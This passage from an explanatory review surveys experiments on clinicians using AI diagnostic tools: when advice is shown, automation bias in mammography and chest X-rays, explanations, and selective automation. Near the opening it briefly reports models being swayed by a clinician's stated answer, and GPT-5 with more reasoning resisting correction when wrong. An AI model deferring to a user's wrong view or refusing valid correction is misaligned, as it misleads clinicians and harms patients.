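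- **Majority voting.** They ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. The share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and about 73% of the helpful steps survived. The improvement looks larger than a clinician would experience, because the 32.1% includes steps that appeared in a single run out of 20, and a clinician normally sees only one run.
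- **More reasoning.** Many models can generate a longer chain of intermediate text before answering. This reduced the effect of misleading notes in GPT-5 and Qwen3, an open model from China, but made no consistent difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at keeping a correct diagnosis when a simulated clinician argued against it, but also harder to correct when it was wrong. When GPT-5 had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a wrong one, it kept the right one 54% of the time without reasoning and 94% with the most reasoning. When GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer 86% of the time without reasoning and 26% with the most reasoning.

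All of this was simulation, and no clinician made a decision based on the output. There is therefore evidence of how the remedies affect the AI inference, but none yet of how they affect the diagnosis.

A simpler precaution addresses the most basic form of the problem, in which the AI copies the physician's answer. The software can analyse the vignette alone while the physician works, store its answer, and reveal it only after the physician has committed to one. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering the clinician's reasoning when a model is easily swayed. They also warn that the risk returns as soon as the AI combines the two opinions, so a hospital that wants a synthesis should show the stored answer unchanged beside it.

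### How far clinicians give way

The physicians in the GPT-4 trial were far more willing to revise than the radiologists who read dog X-rays. The physicians' actionable score changed in 64 of 146 cases. Fourteen of the 43 clinician-first physicians exchanged no further messages with the AI after pasting in their answers, but all 14 still changed something.

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) observed physicians deferring to the AI even more. They tested PULSE, a language model trained on medical text that searches the research literature before it answers, on 82 difficult cases from endocrinology, the specialty that treats hormone disorders. PULSE's leading diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. Working alone, junior specialists were right in 35% and one senior specialist in 66%.

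Five junior specialists, the clinician-first group, diagnosed each case alone, then read PULSE's analysis and diagnosed it again. Another three junior specialists and three residents, the concurrent group, had the analysis from the start. Final accuracy was similar, with individuals scoring 48% to 56% in the clinician-first group and 45% to 62% in the concurrent group. The clinician-first specialists corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors, while the radiologists in the dog study revised only 5% of the judgments on which they and the AI disagreed.

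The order also had opposite effects on agreement with the AI in the two experiments. In the veterinary experiment, showing the AI's output early brought final decisions slightly closer to it. With PULSE, the correlation between the physicians' final diagnoses and the AI's was higher in the clinician-first group (0.72 to 0.88) than in the concurrent group (0.29 to 0.75).

A high correlation could just mean that both were right about the same cases. We can use the published shares of right and wrong answers to separate the cases by whether PULSE was right. The counts below are calculated from those shares, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest individual.

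| | Clinician-first | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE right (47 cases): physician also right | 37 to 43 | 27 to 41 |
| PULSE wrong (35 cases): physician right | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |

All five specialists in the clinician-first group recorded their own answers first, but at least one still ended up wrong on every case that PULSE got wrong, and none was right on more than three of those cases. If the pattern is real, it reverses the break-even rule from the veterinary experiment, and showing the AI's answer early would help where the AI is often wrong.

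There are good reasons to doubt that the order caused this. Huang and colleagues describe no random assignment, and the two groups contained different people, with residents in only one. The three specialists in the concurrent group differed in accuracy by almost 15 points, more than any plausible effect of order. Some of the 35 cases may have been too hard for the clinician-first specialists, with or without the AI. Physicians who receive an analysis along with the case may also not read it closely, which would lower their agreement with it for reasons unrelated to independent judgment.

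Still, the contrast with the dog X-rays is large, and several features of the tasks could explain it. The radiologists saw a confidence figure and a red triangle, while the physicians read a reasoned argument. The GPT-4 trial also required physicians to decide whether to keep or revise each set of answers, whereas radiologists could move on without touching any of the 33 boxes. The AI's lead over the clinicians also differed, at about 4 points for the dog X-rays, 12 to 15 for the GPT-4 vignettes and more than 20 for PULSE. Clinicians who sense that the software is more accurate than they are have a reason to defer to it, although they may then also defer when it is wrong. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

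### A quality check on sleep recordings

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, compared the two orders in a task with no language model. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. The AI was a neural network adapted from DeepSleep, a 2021 design. In two conditions, its suggestions were on the screen from the start. In the other two, which were clinician-first, the scorers marked the recording alone and then used the suggestions as a quality check. One condition in each pair also included explanations of the AI's suggestions.

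The timing of the AI's help made no significant difference to how accurately scorers marked individual arousals. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of true events that a scorer finds with the share of marked events that are true. Relative to the AI's own F1 score, scorers did 3% better with help from the start, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% worse to 8% better.

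However, clinicians mostly use the number of arousals per hour, and total counts were much more accurate with the quality check. Scorers tended to count too few arousals, but their shortfall was 24 percentage points smaller with the quality check. Relative to the AI's error, their error with the quality check was about a quarter of their error with help from the start.

Timing may explain little of that second figure. Each condition used a different recording, which was the same for every scorer, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of the recording. The paper's results for the whole night imply that the AI marked 58% and 35% too many events on the two quality-check recordings, and 13% and 10% too many on the other two. A scorer who made the same error on every recording would look about four times better against the AI on the first pair, because the AI did worse there.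 The scorers stopped at 1 a.m., so the whole-night figures are only a rough guide. An AI that marks more events also gives a cautious scorer more to accept, which could explain part of the smaller shortfall.

The measured benefit of the quality check also depended on the reference standard. The comparisons of timing used scoring from routine clinical practice, the same source as the AI's training labels. By that standard, the check raised the scorers' F1 score from 0.42 to 0.56. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the participants' own unaided scoring, and by that standard the check left the F1 score at 0.57. Scorers found more true events (84%, up from 69%), but a smaller share of what they marked was true (44%, down from 51%). The scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so neither standard is reliable. They may have learned the training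 hospital's style of scoring from the AI without becoming more accurate overall.

During the quality check, the scorers added many events and removed very few, and when the AI gave no explanations, only one of the eight removed any. The radiologists in the veterinary experiment also added more than they withdrew. If this is a general habit, clinicians who take a second look will mostly catch what they missed and leave their own false alarms in place.

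The quality check took about twice as long as having the AI's help from the start. The median session lasted 38 minutes rather than 18 without explanations, and 66 rather than 36 with them. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start, and one of them cited speed and confidence. Another scorer warned that this could tempt newcomers to rely on the AI too much. Experienced scorers can be tempted too, since one of the eight finished a session in five minutes by looking only at the stretches that the AI had marked. This worked well on that recording because the AI performed well, but the scorer could not have found any arousal that the AI had missed.

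The difference in time was much smaller in the GPT-4 trial. AI-first physicians took 631 seconds per case and clinician-first physicians took 688, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Six clinician-first physicians had not followed the procedure on every case, for example by leaving out their own answers when they consulted the AI. Excluding them widened the gap to 92 seconds (p = 0.016), but removing people from only one group weakens the protection against bias that randomisation gives. The task probably matters more than the order, because a physician can compare two short lists of diagnoses in a minute or two, while a sleep scorer may have to go through three hours of recording again.

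### Where the experiments agree and clash

None of the four experiments found a clear difference in overall accuracy between the orders, but none could have detected a gap of 2 or 3 points, which could matter to a hospital that reads thousands of scans. By the same approximation as before, the veterinary experiment could detect a gap of about 4 points or more, and the GPT-4 trial a gap of about 7 or more. Adding participants would not have fixed the comparison in the other two studies, because the sleep study had one recording per condition and the PULSE study had no randomised groups.

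The secondary results favor different orders. AI-first physicians made better actionable decisions with GPT-4, and clinician-first scorers produced better counts of arousals. Each result has a possible explanation that doesn't involve the clinician's psychology. GPT-4 may have given worse advice once it had the physician's answers, and the sleep recordings differed between conditions. Neither result is a good basis for choosing a workflow.

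The conflicting findings on agreement are harder to dismiss because they concern the reason for having clinicians answer first. Yan's trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they had answered first, and the radiologists in the dog study kept nearly all their first answers, but the specialists who used PULSE abandoned many of theirs. Answering first seems to protect clinicians from bad advice when they trust their own answer, which may depend on how capable the AI looks and how persuasive its output is. As language models improve, clinicians may give up their own answers more often, including in the shrinking number of cases where they are right and the AI is wrong. A hospital can check for this by recording each clinician's first and final answers and counting how often a correct first answer is abandoned.

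The results conflict less on preference. Participants rated early display more useful in the veterinary experiment, and most preferred it in the sleep study. In the GPT-4 trial, at least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But each physician had tried only one order, and people who volunteer for a study of AI are likely to favour AI already.

In the table, "early" means that the AI inference appeared before or together with the clinician's own judgment, and "late" means after it.

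| | Fogliato and colleagues | Everett and colleagues | Kraft and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Findings on dog X-rays | Diagnosis and next steps in written cases | Arousals in sleep recordings | Diagnosis in difficult endocrinology cases |
| Participants | 19 radiologists | 70 physicians | 8 sleep scorers | 8 junior specialists and 3 residents |
| AI used | X-ray classifier described in 2021 | Customised GPT-4, used in winter 2024–25 | Network adapted from DeepSleep (2021), study published in 2025 | PULSE, study published in 2026 |
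| Assignment | Random, with groups balanced by experience | Random, by session | Everyone tried both orders, on different recordings | Separate groups, no random assignment described |
| Accuracy | 91% early, 90% late | 85% early, 82% late; actionable decisions 8.9 points better early | No clear difference on single events; counts better late | 45–62% early, 48–56% late |
| Agreement with the AI | 91% early, 89% late | Not reported by order | Not reported by order | Correlation 0.29–0.75 early, 0.72–0.88 late |
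| Time | No clear difference | 631 seconds per case early, 688 late | 18 or 36 minutes early, 38 or 66 late | Not reported by order |
| Preference | Early display rated more useful | Similar ratings, with each physician trying one order | 6 of 8 preferred early | Not reported |

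## Experiments on what the display shows and on wrong advice

The experiments on order also differed in what they displayed, from a red triangle to a written argument, which may partly explain why some clinicians revised their first answers far more often than others. Sheng and colleagues identified 15 kinds of information across 43 clinical AI interfaces and noted that some common design choices rested mainly on the designers' own views. Researchers have tested few of them. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed work published up to May 2025 and found 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, that measured what changes the effect of AI advice. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

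### Flags, probabilities and marked regions

A binary flag turns a score into a yes or no and hides how close the score was to the cutoff. In the veterinary experiment, the jump in positive diagnoses at the cutoff was 13 points larger when radiologists saw the flags early.

Showing the AI's probabilities gives clinicians information that a flag leaves out. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (2024), Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues asked 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital to diagnose 30 cases of suspected retinal disease. Ten cases came without AI, ten with a bar chart of the AI's probability for each diagnosis, and ten with the bar chart plus a coloured overlay marking abnormal features on the scan. The researchers chose cases that were difficult for the AI. It was wrong on 20% of them and ambiguous on 40%, meaning that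 it gave more than one diagnosis a high probability.

The optometrists matched the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the bars and 68% with the bars and overlay. Each format had its own ten cases, matched for diagnosis and difficulty, so some of the difference may come from the cases. The difference between no AI and the bars was no longer significant after excluding three cases of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of tissue on the retina. The experiment didn't test a diagnosis shown without probabilities, so it can't show whether a plain flag would have done better or worse.

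When the AI's leading diagnosis was right, the overlay made optometrists less accurate. They were correct in 199 of 210 answers with the bars alone and 174 of 210 with the overlay. When the AI was wrong, they were correct in 25 of 90 answers with the bars alone and 30 of 90 with the overlay. In one case the AI called the eye normal, but the overlay coloured small patches as epiretinal membrane, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed the membrane. All but one had agreed with "normal" on the matching case without an overlay. By the break-even rule from the veterinary experiment, these figures imply that the overlay would help overall only if the AI were right on fewer than about a third of cases. Carmichael and colleagues caution that the reference standard was imperfect, so the overlay may sometimes have pointed to something real. The optometrists reported more trust in the AI when they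 had the overlay.

A marked region draws the reader's attention, and its absence can suggest that there is nothing to find. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured both effects with Lunit, a commercial product that outlines suspicious areas on a mammogram and scores each from 0 to 100. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with outlines around every area that scored 10 or more. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because everyone read without AI first, practice could have affected the second reading, but it would normally raise sensitivity.

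On 14 mammograms without cancer that the software had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, the opposite of what automation bias predicts. The scores may explain this, because a low score next to an outline can reassure the reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software outlined three areas with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software, but only two did with it. Median reading time was 25 seconds with no outlines and 34 seconds with four or more, though images with many outlines may be slower to read anyway.

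Directing attention can also help. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported an eye-tracking study in which AI support improved cancer detection and radiologists gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. This narrower focus is a disadvantage when the cancer lies outside the areas the AI has marked.

### Error rates, wording and the source of advice

Clinicians can be told an AI's error rate before they see its answer on a particular patient. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which sharing the AI's performance figures increased clinicians' trust, but they report no result on whether clinicians then became more selective about following its advice. Other experiments gave jurors an error rate, but they measured how jurors assigned blame, not how clinicians made diagnoses. A single accuracy figure could also mislead clinicians, because the share of the AI's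 flags that are correct varies between departments. The share for the clinician's own department would be more useful.

The wording of advice also matters. Descriptive advice reports a finding, such as "features consistent with a bleed", while prescriptive advice gives an instruction, such as "call neurosurgery". Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two, in which prescriptive advice increased agreement with the AI. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, so this is a reason for caution with prescriptive advice when an AI is often wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw a numerical risk beside an explicit interpretation, so the design can't separate the effect of the number from that of the words.

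Clinicians may also respond to the apparent source of the advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

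Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had written it, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. A hospital whose staff say they are sceptical of AI therefore can't assume that they will resist its errors. The effect of the label may differ in real screening. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes an analysis of a Swedish screening trial that suggests radiologists relied differently on AI and on a colleague's judgment.

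Gaube and colleagues also classified 28% of radiologists as susceptible because they got both cases with bad advice wrong. Another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Two cases per person are too few to show that there are two kinds of radiologist. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case right, about a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right. A hospital that wants to know which of its clinicians need help with wrong advice would have to test them on many more than two cases.

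### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The best-known numbers on wrong advice come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard scale of breast imaging findings that guides the next step in care. A purported AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions, presented as a training set, were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

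| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | Moderately experienced (11) | Very experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion correct | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Suggestion wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. This group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

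The radiologists never rated the same mammograms without the AI, so those figures don't measure how much it reduced their accuracy. The correct and wrong suggestions also accompanied different images, which may have differed in difficulty.

Experiments with simulated advice also can't show how often a real AI's mistakes would be obvious to the radiologist and how often they would occur on images that the radiologist finds hard too. Researchers can put a wrong suggestion on any image, while a real AI makes errors for reasons such as poor image quality or an unusual lesion.

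Overall accuracy also depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. With 30% wrong, as in the main set, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy works out at about 62%. If 5% had been wrong and they had responded to each error in the same way, it would have been 77%. They might have responded differently, however, because frequent errors can make people suspicious and a long run of correct suggestions can lower their guard. The experiment exaggerates how often wrong advice would arise in practice, but it may understate how easily a rare error would get through, although the ten correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged trust.

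A newer experiment by Taib and colleagues removes one of these doubts, because its AI errors came from a working product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed far more of the cancers that the software missed. But 28 of the 60 cases were AI errors, so this experiment is also little help in estimating how often such harm would occur.

Experience offered more protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed scans, with and without AI, on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of them unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each group made only 30 readings in each condition. Readers who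 know what harmless variations look like can dismiss a false mark, but that knowledge helps less when the AI misses a cancer, because there is no mark to check.

### Why experience with an AI may not correct trust in it

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians learn from their patients' outcomes when to trust an AI. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

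The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. The correct rating was

effectiveness = (recovery rate with the drug) − (recovery rate without it).

In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 50. In Experiment 2, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without treatment, so the correct rating was 0. The patient counts below are calculated from the average treatment rates.

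| | Experiment 1: high sensitivity | Experiment 1: low sensitivity | Experiment 2: high sensitivity | Experiment 2: low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, of 30 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Patients left untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels, which made it harder to discover that the labels were wrong. In Experiment 1, they left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. Following the labels also made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, simply because more of the first group received a drug that worked.

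That can't explain Experiment 2, where recovery didn't depend on treatment. Physicians left 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and most of those 19 recovered, yet physicians still gave the useless drug an average rating of 47. For the "high sensitivity" patients, the average ratings in both experiments were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have rated the drug by that percentage alone, without comparing it with the recovery rate among untreated patients.

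The two groups differed only in the AI labels they saw, so the labels account for the gap between them (18.5 points in Experiment 1 and 20.4 in Experiment 2). No physicians worked without labels, so the experiments can't show that the labels caused the whole overestimate. No physicians received the same labels from a human either, so the failure to learn may not be specific to AI. In Experiment 1, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

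The physicians may have had good reason to follow the AI, because a physician who starts out believing the labels can't confidently reject them after 60 patients. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their recovery rates is about 14 percentage points, so a real difference of 20 points would be hard to rule out. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been reasonable when the disease was unfamiliar and nobody had said whether the system was validated. They recruited participants online and relied on them to state their own profession, and they advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

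Even so, these physicians had better feedback than most clinicians get. They saw every outcome immediately, and the labels had no value. In a hospital, a clinician may learn the outcome weeks later, or only a different doctor may learn it, and a disease missed in a patient the AI cleared may never be found. Time spent using a system is therefore weak evidence that a clinician knows when to trust it. A hospital can pool outcomes across clinicians, compare patients who had the same treatment but different AI labels, and follow up a random sample of those the AI cleared. With 1,000 treated patients under each label, the standard error would shrink from 14 points to about 2, though the hospital would still need to adjust for differences between real patients.

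### Making clinicians think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer, wait, or write down a reason for their decision. Its best result comes from Yan's study of trainee teachers, who resisted misleading advice better when they gave their own answer before seeing it.

Recording a reading before seeing the AI's recommendation helped breast radiologists much less in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the results from the session without heatmaps. Radiologists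 who saw the AI's recommendation first followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Those who had already recorded a reading switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

The 2-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, even if every judgment is treated as independent. The real protection could be even smaller, because the AI-first figure may include cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category without help. These radiologists gave up their first readings far more readily than those who read dog X-rays.

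Forcing clinicians to assess a case before they see the AI's advice can be slow and unpopular, as it was among the sleep scorers. But in *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians who had tried a decision-support system preferred to complete their own assessment before using its recommendation. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that clinicians first read the case unaided and record their findings in writing.

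### Explanations, training and displays of uncertainty

In the same experiment, heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output, reduced how often radiologists followed wrong advice more than answering first did. With heatmaps, radiologists followed altered recommendations in 17.8% of AI-first cases, down from 36.1%. When they answered first, they switched to a wrong answer in 17.2% of cases, down from 33.9%. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, and their AI-first rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. On unaltered cases, radiologists were 90.1% accurate with AI and heatmaps and 86.2% accurate alone.

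The effect may be smaller in practice. The heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the mammograms twice. The researchers also changed the recommended category, and if they left the heatmap unchanged, it may have contradicted the new category and revealed the error. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap and recommendation come from the same faulty analysis.

In Jackson and colleagues' review, 13 studies tested whether explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Three studies found that explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, because they made its errors more convincing. Explanations of the individual case worked better than general descriptions of the model. Explanations also take time to read. Sessions in the sleep study were nearly twice as long with them, though the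 recordings also differed.

Training has less support. Jackson and colleagues found that teaching clinicians about AI didn't change their trust in it, and that knowing more about AI either had no effect on their decisions or made them worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Untrained physicians might have done worse, so this doesn't show that training is useless. Gaube and colleagues suggest having clinicians practise on cases chosen to reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses, but they didn't test this approach. Vinas and colleagues' results suggest that an instructor should point out the AI's errors, because physicians may not recognise them just by seeing the outcomes. Practising only on correct outputs, as in Dratsch and colleagues' first ten mammograms, would teach clinicians to trust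 the AI too much.

Displaying the AI's uncertainty should help clinicians decide which outputs to check if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that findings given a probability of 80% are present about 80% of the time. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of such displays. In one, diagnostic performance improved overall but declined when the AI expressed high certainty. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but did not help non-experts. Displayed uncertainty can also make people reject good advice, as it did among the pharmacists who turned down correctly filled prescriptions.

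Most displays show uncertainty only for what the AI has found, not for what it may have missed. The breast-screening readers could dismiss a false outline because it had a low score, but a cancer the AI missed had no outline or score. Lowering the cutoff would reveal some of those cancers, but it would also give readers more outlines to check on all the other mammograms.

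## Models of which cases to show and which to automate

The experiments so far assigned a clinician to every case and varied what the clinician saw. A hospital could also use selective automation, which lets the AI decide some cases alone and sends the rest to clinicians. Whether this works better than assistance depends on how well clinicians combine the AI's prediction with their own reading. Economists have measured how well they do this and used the results to calculate who should decide each case.

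### Chest X-rays with and without the AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. A radiologist saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's context (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray.

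Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each of these forms, and never saw a patient twice. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, each read 60 patients in all four forms, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 each read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes when the AI's probability appears.

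Five chest specialists set the reference standard by estimating the probability of each finding from the patient's X-ray and context. A finding counted as present if their average exceeded 50%, so accuracy means agreement with this panel. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI separated patients with and without these findings better than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet showing its probabilities to the radiologists did not improve their average accuracy, even though their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer per patient. Context, by contrast, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' standard.

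The average effect was zero because gains and losses canceled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a probability near zero, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability.

The study's radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, and paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. This weakens the usual objection to reader studies, that participants try less hard than they do at work. Agarwal and colleagues have circulated the paper since 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not peer-review its working papers.

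### Two errors in combining evidence

Better information should not make a rational reader worse, because the reader could always disregard it. Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses by comparing the radiologists with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to state in odds. Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. A radiologist who sees an AI output should multiply their own odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that output to patients with the finding than to patients without it. The researchers fitted a version of the rule that allows for mistakes:

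log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

A perfect Bayesian has b = d = 1. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of only b = 0.26, compared with d = 0.88 for their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and it is a cause of under-reliance. If a radiologist's own probability is 50% and the AI's output should cut the odds twentyfold, the right answer is about 5%, but a weight of 0.26 leaves the radiologist at 31%. That wastes much of the AI's information, but 31% is still better than 50%, so underweighting alone only makes the AI less helpful.

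The other error can make the AI harmful. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so part of the AI's output reflects evidence the radiologist has already counted. To account for this, a Bayesian radiologist would calculate the likelihood ratio of the AI's output only among patients about whom they had formed the same opinion. The radiologists instead treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading.

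This can push a diagnosis the wrong way. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a suspicious shadow in 160 patients, and the AI gives 60 of those 160 a 30% probability of pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| AI output is 30% | 18 | 42 | 30% |
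| Both | 16 | 24 | 40% |

A patient with a shadow has a 50% chance of pneumonia. If the AI's output is 30%, the chance falls to 40%, because the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is pneumonia. But 30% is well above the 10% average for all patients, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will become more suspicious. The AI gives this output to 18% of patients with pneumonia and 4.7% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Multiplying the radiologist's odds of 1 by 3.9 gives a probability of 79%. With the weight of 0.26, the radiologist ends up at 59%, still above 50% when the correct figure is 40%.

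In this example, underweighting the AI reduces the error from double counting. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, would move their estimate from 59% towards 79%, further from the correct 40%.

The same pattern appeared in the experiment. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised radiologists' probabilities on average, while a Bayesian would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that a radiologist who ignored the overlap would update in the wrong direction on 22.5% of readings. On those readings, the AI did move radiologists further from the standard.

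The size of the underweighting is less certain than its existence. The estimate of b ranges from 0.25 to 0.53 depending on how the model treats the overlap, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. Results also varied among radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. Seeing 50 example X-rays with the AI's output beforehand was not enough to prevent the errors.

### Who should decide which X-ray

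Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to calculate who should decide each case, given the AI's probability: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI. The best choice is the one that minimises

m × (expected diagnostic loss) + cost of the radiologist's time,

where m is the cost of a missed finding in dollars. The loss counts a miss as 1 and a false alarm as about a half, a ratio estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations. A radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI costs nothing.

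For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100, which is implausibly low for a finding that affects treatment. When misses are very costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases and should read most of those without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, showing them the AI's output would be worthwhile far more often. Even then, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone when a miss costs $10,000, because a radiologist's reading would not change the decision.

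These shares apply to one finding at a time. If a radiologist still has to open an X-ray to check for a fracture, having the AI decide about opacity saves little time, so the savings depend on whether the AI can clear the whole image. The calculation also assumes that radiologists will read cases the same way after the policy starts. But a radiologist who knows that the hospital has automated the easy cases can infer that the AI was uncertain about the remaining ones, and may read them differently.

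### The function V(x)

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026; first version 2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method that accounts for this change in expectations. It reduces everything about the human side to one function:

V(x) = the probability that a person decides a case correctly after learning that the AI's probability is x.

The method requires calibrated probabilities, so an AI that decides alone and picks the likelier answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The highest accuracy available for a case is therefore

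W(x) = the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x.

It follows that a person should decide the cases where V(x) is the largest, and the AI should decide the rest. A person who used the AI's probability perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy it. If accuracy is the only goal, automation is therefore useful only because people use the AI's probability imperfectly.

Estimating V(x) takes one experiment. Researchers show people the AI's exact probability on many cases, record whether each decision is correct, and fit a smooth curve of accuracy against x. A hospital whose software already displays probabilities could use its own records instead, if it can establish the right answer for a fair sample of cases.

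The curve also determines how much to disclose. Suppose the AI gives one case a probability of 0.2 and another 0.4. If the display reports only that both belong to a group averaging 0.3, the expected accuracy on each is V(0.3). If it gives the exact figures, the expected accuracy is the average of V(0.2) and V(0.4). The exact figures are better when the curve is convex (bends upwards). Part of the curve can bend the other way if, for example, people stop making an effort once the AI seems confident, and vaguer information may then be better.

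All of this assumes that accuracy depends only on x, not on how the AI arrived at its probability or which cases the hospital automates. The assumption can hold even if people reason badly or put in less effort when the AI is confident. It usually fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, as a radiologist and an image classifier do. This overlap caused double counting in the chest X-ray experiment, and it is a serious obstacle to using the method in medical imaging.

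### An example with invented numbers
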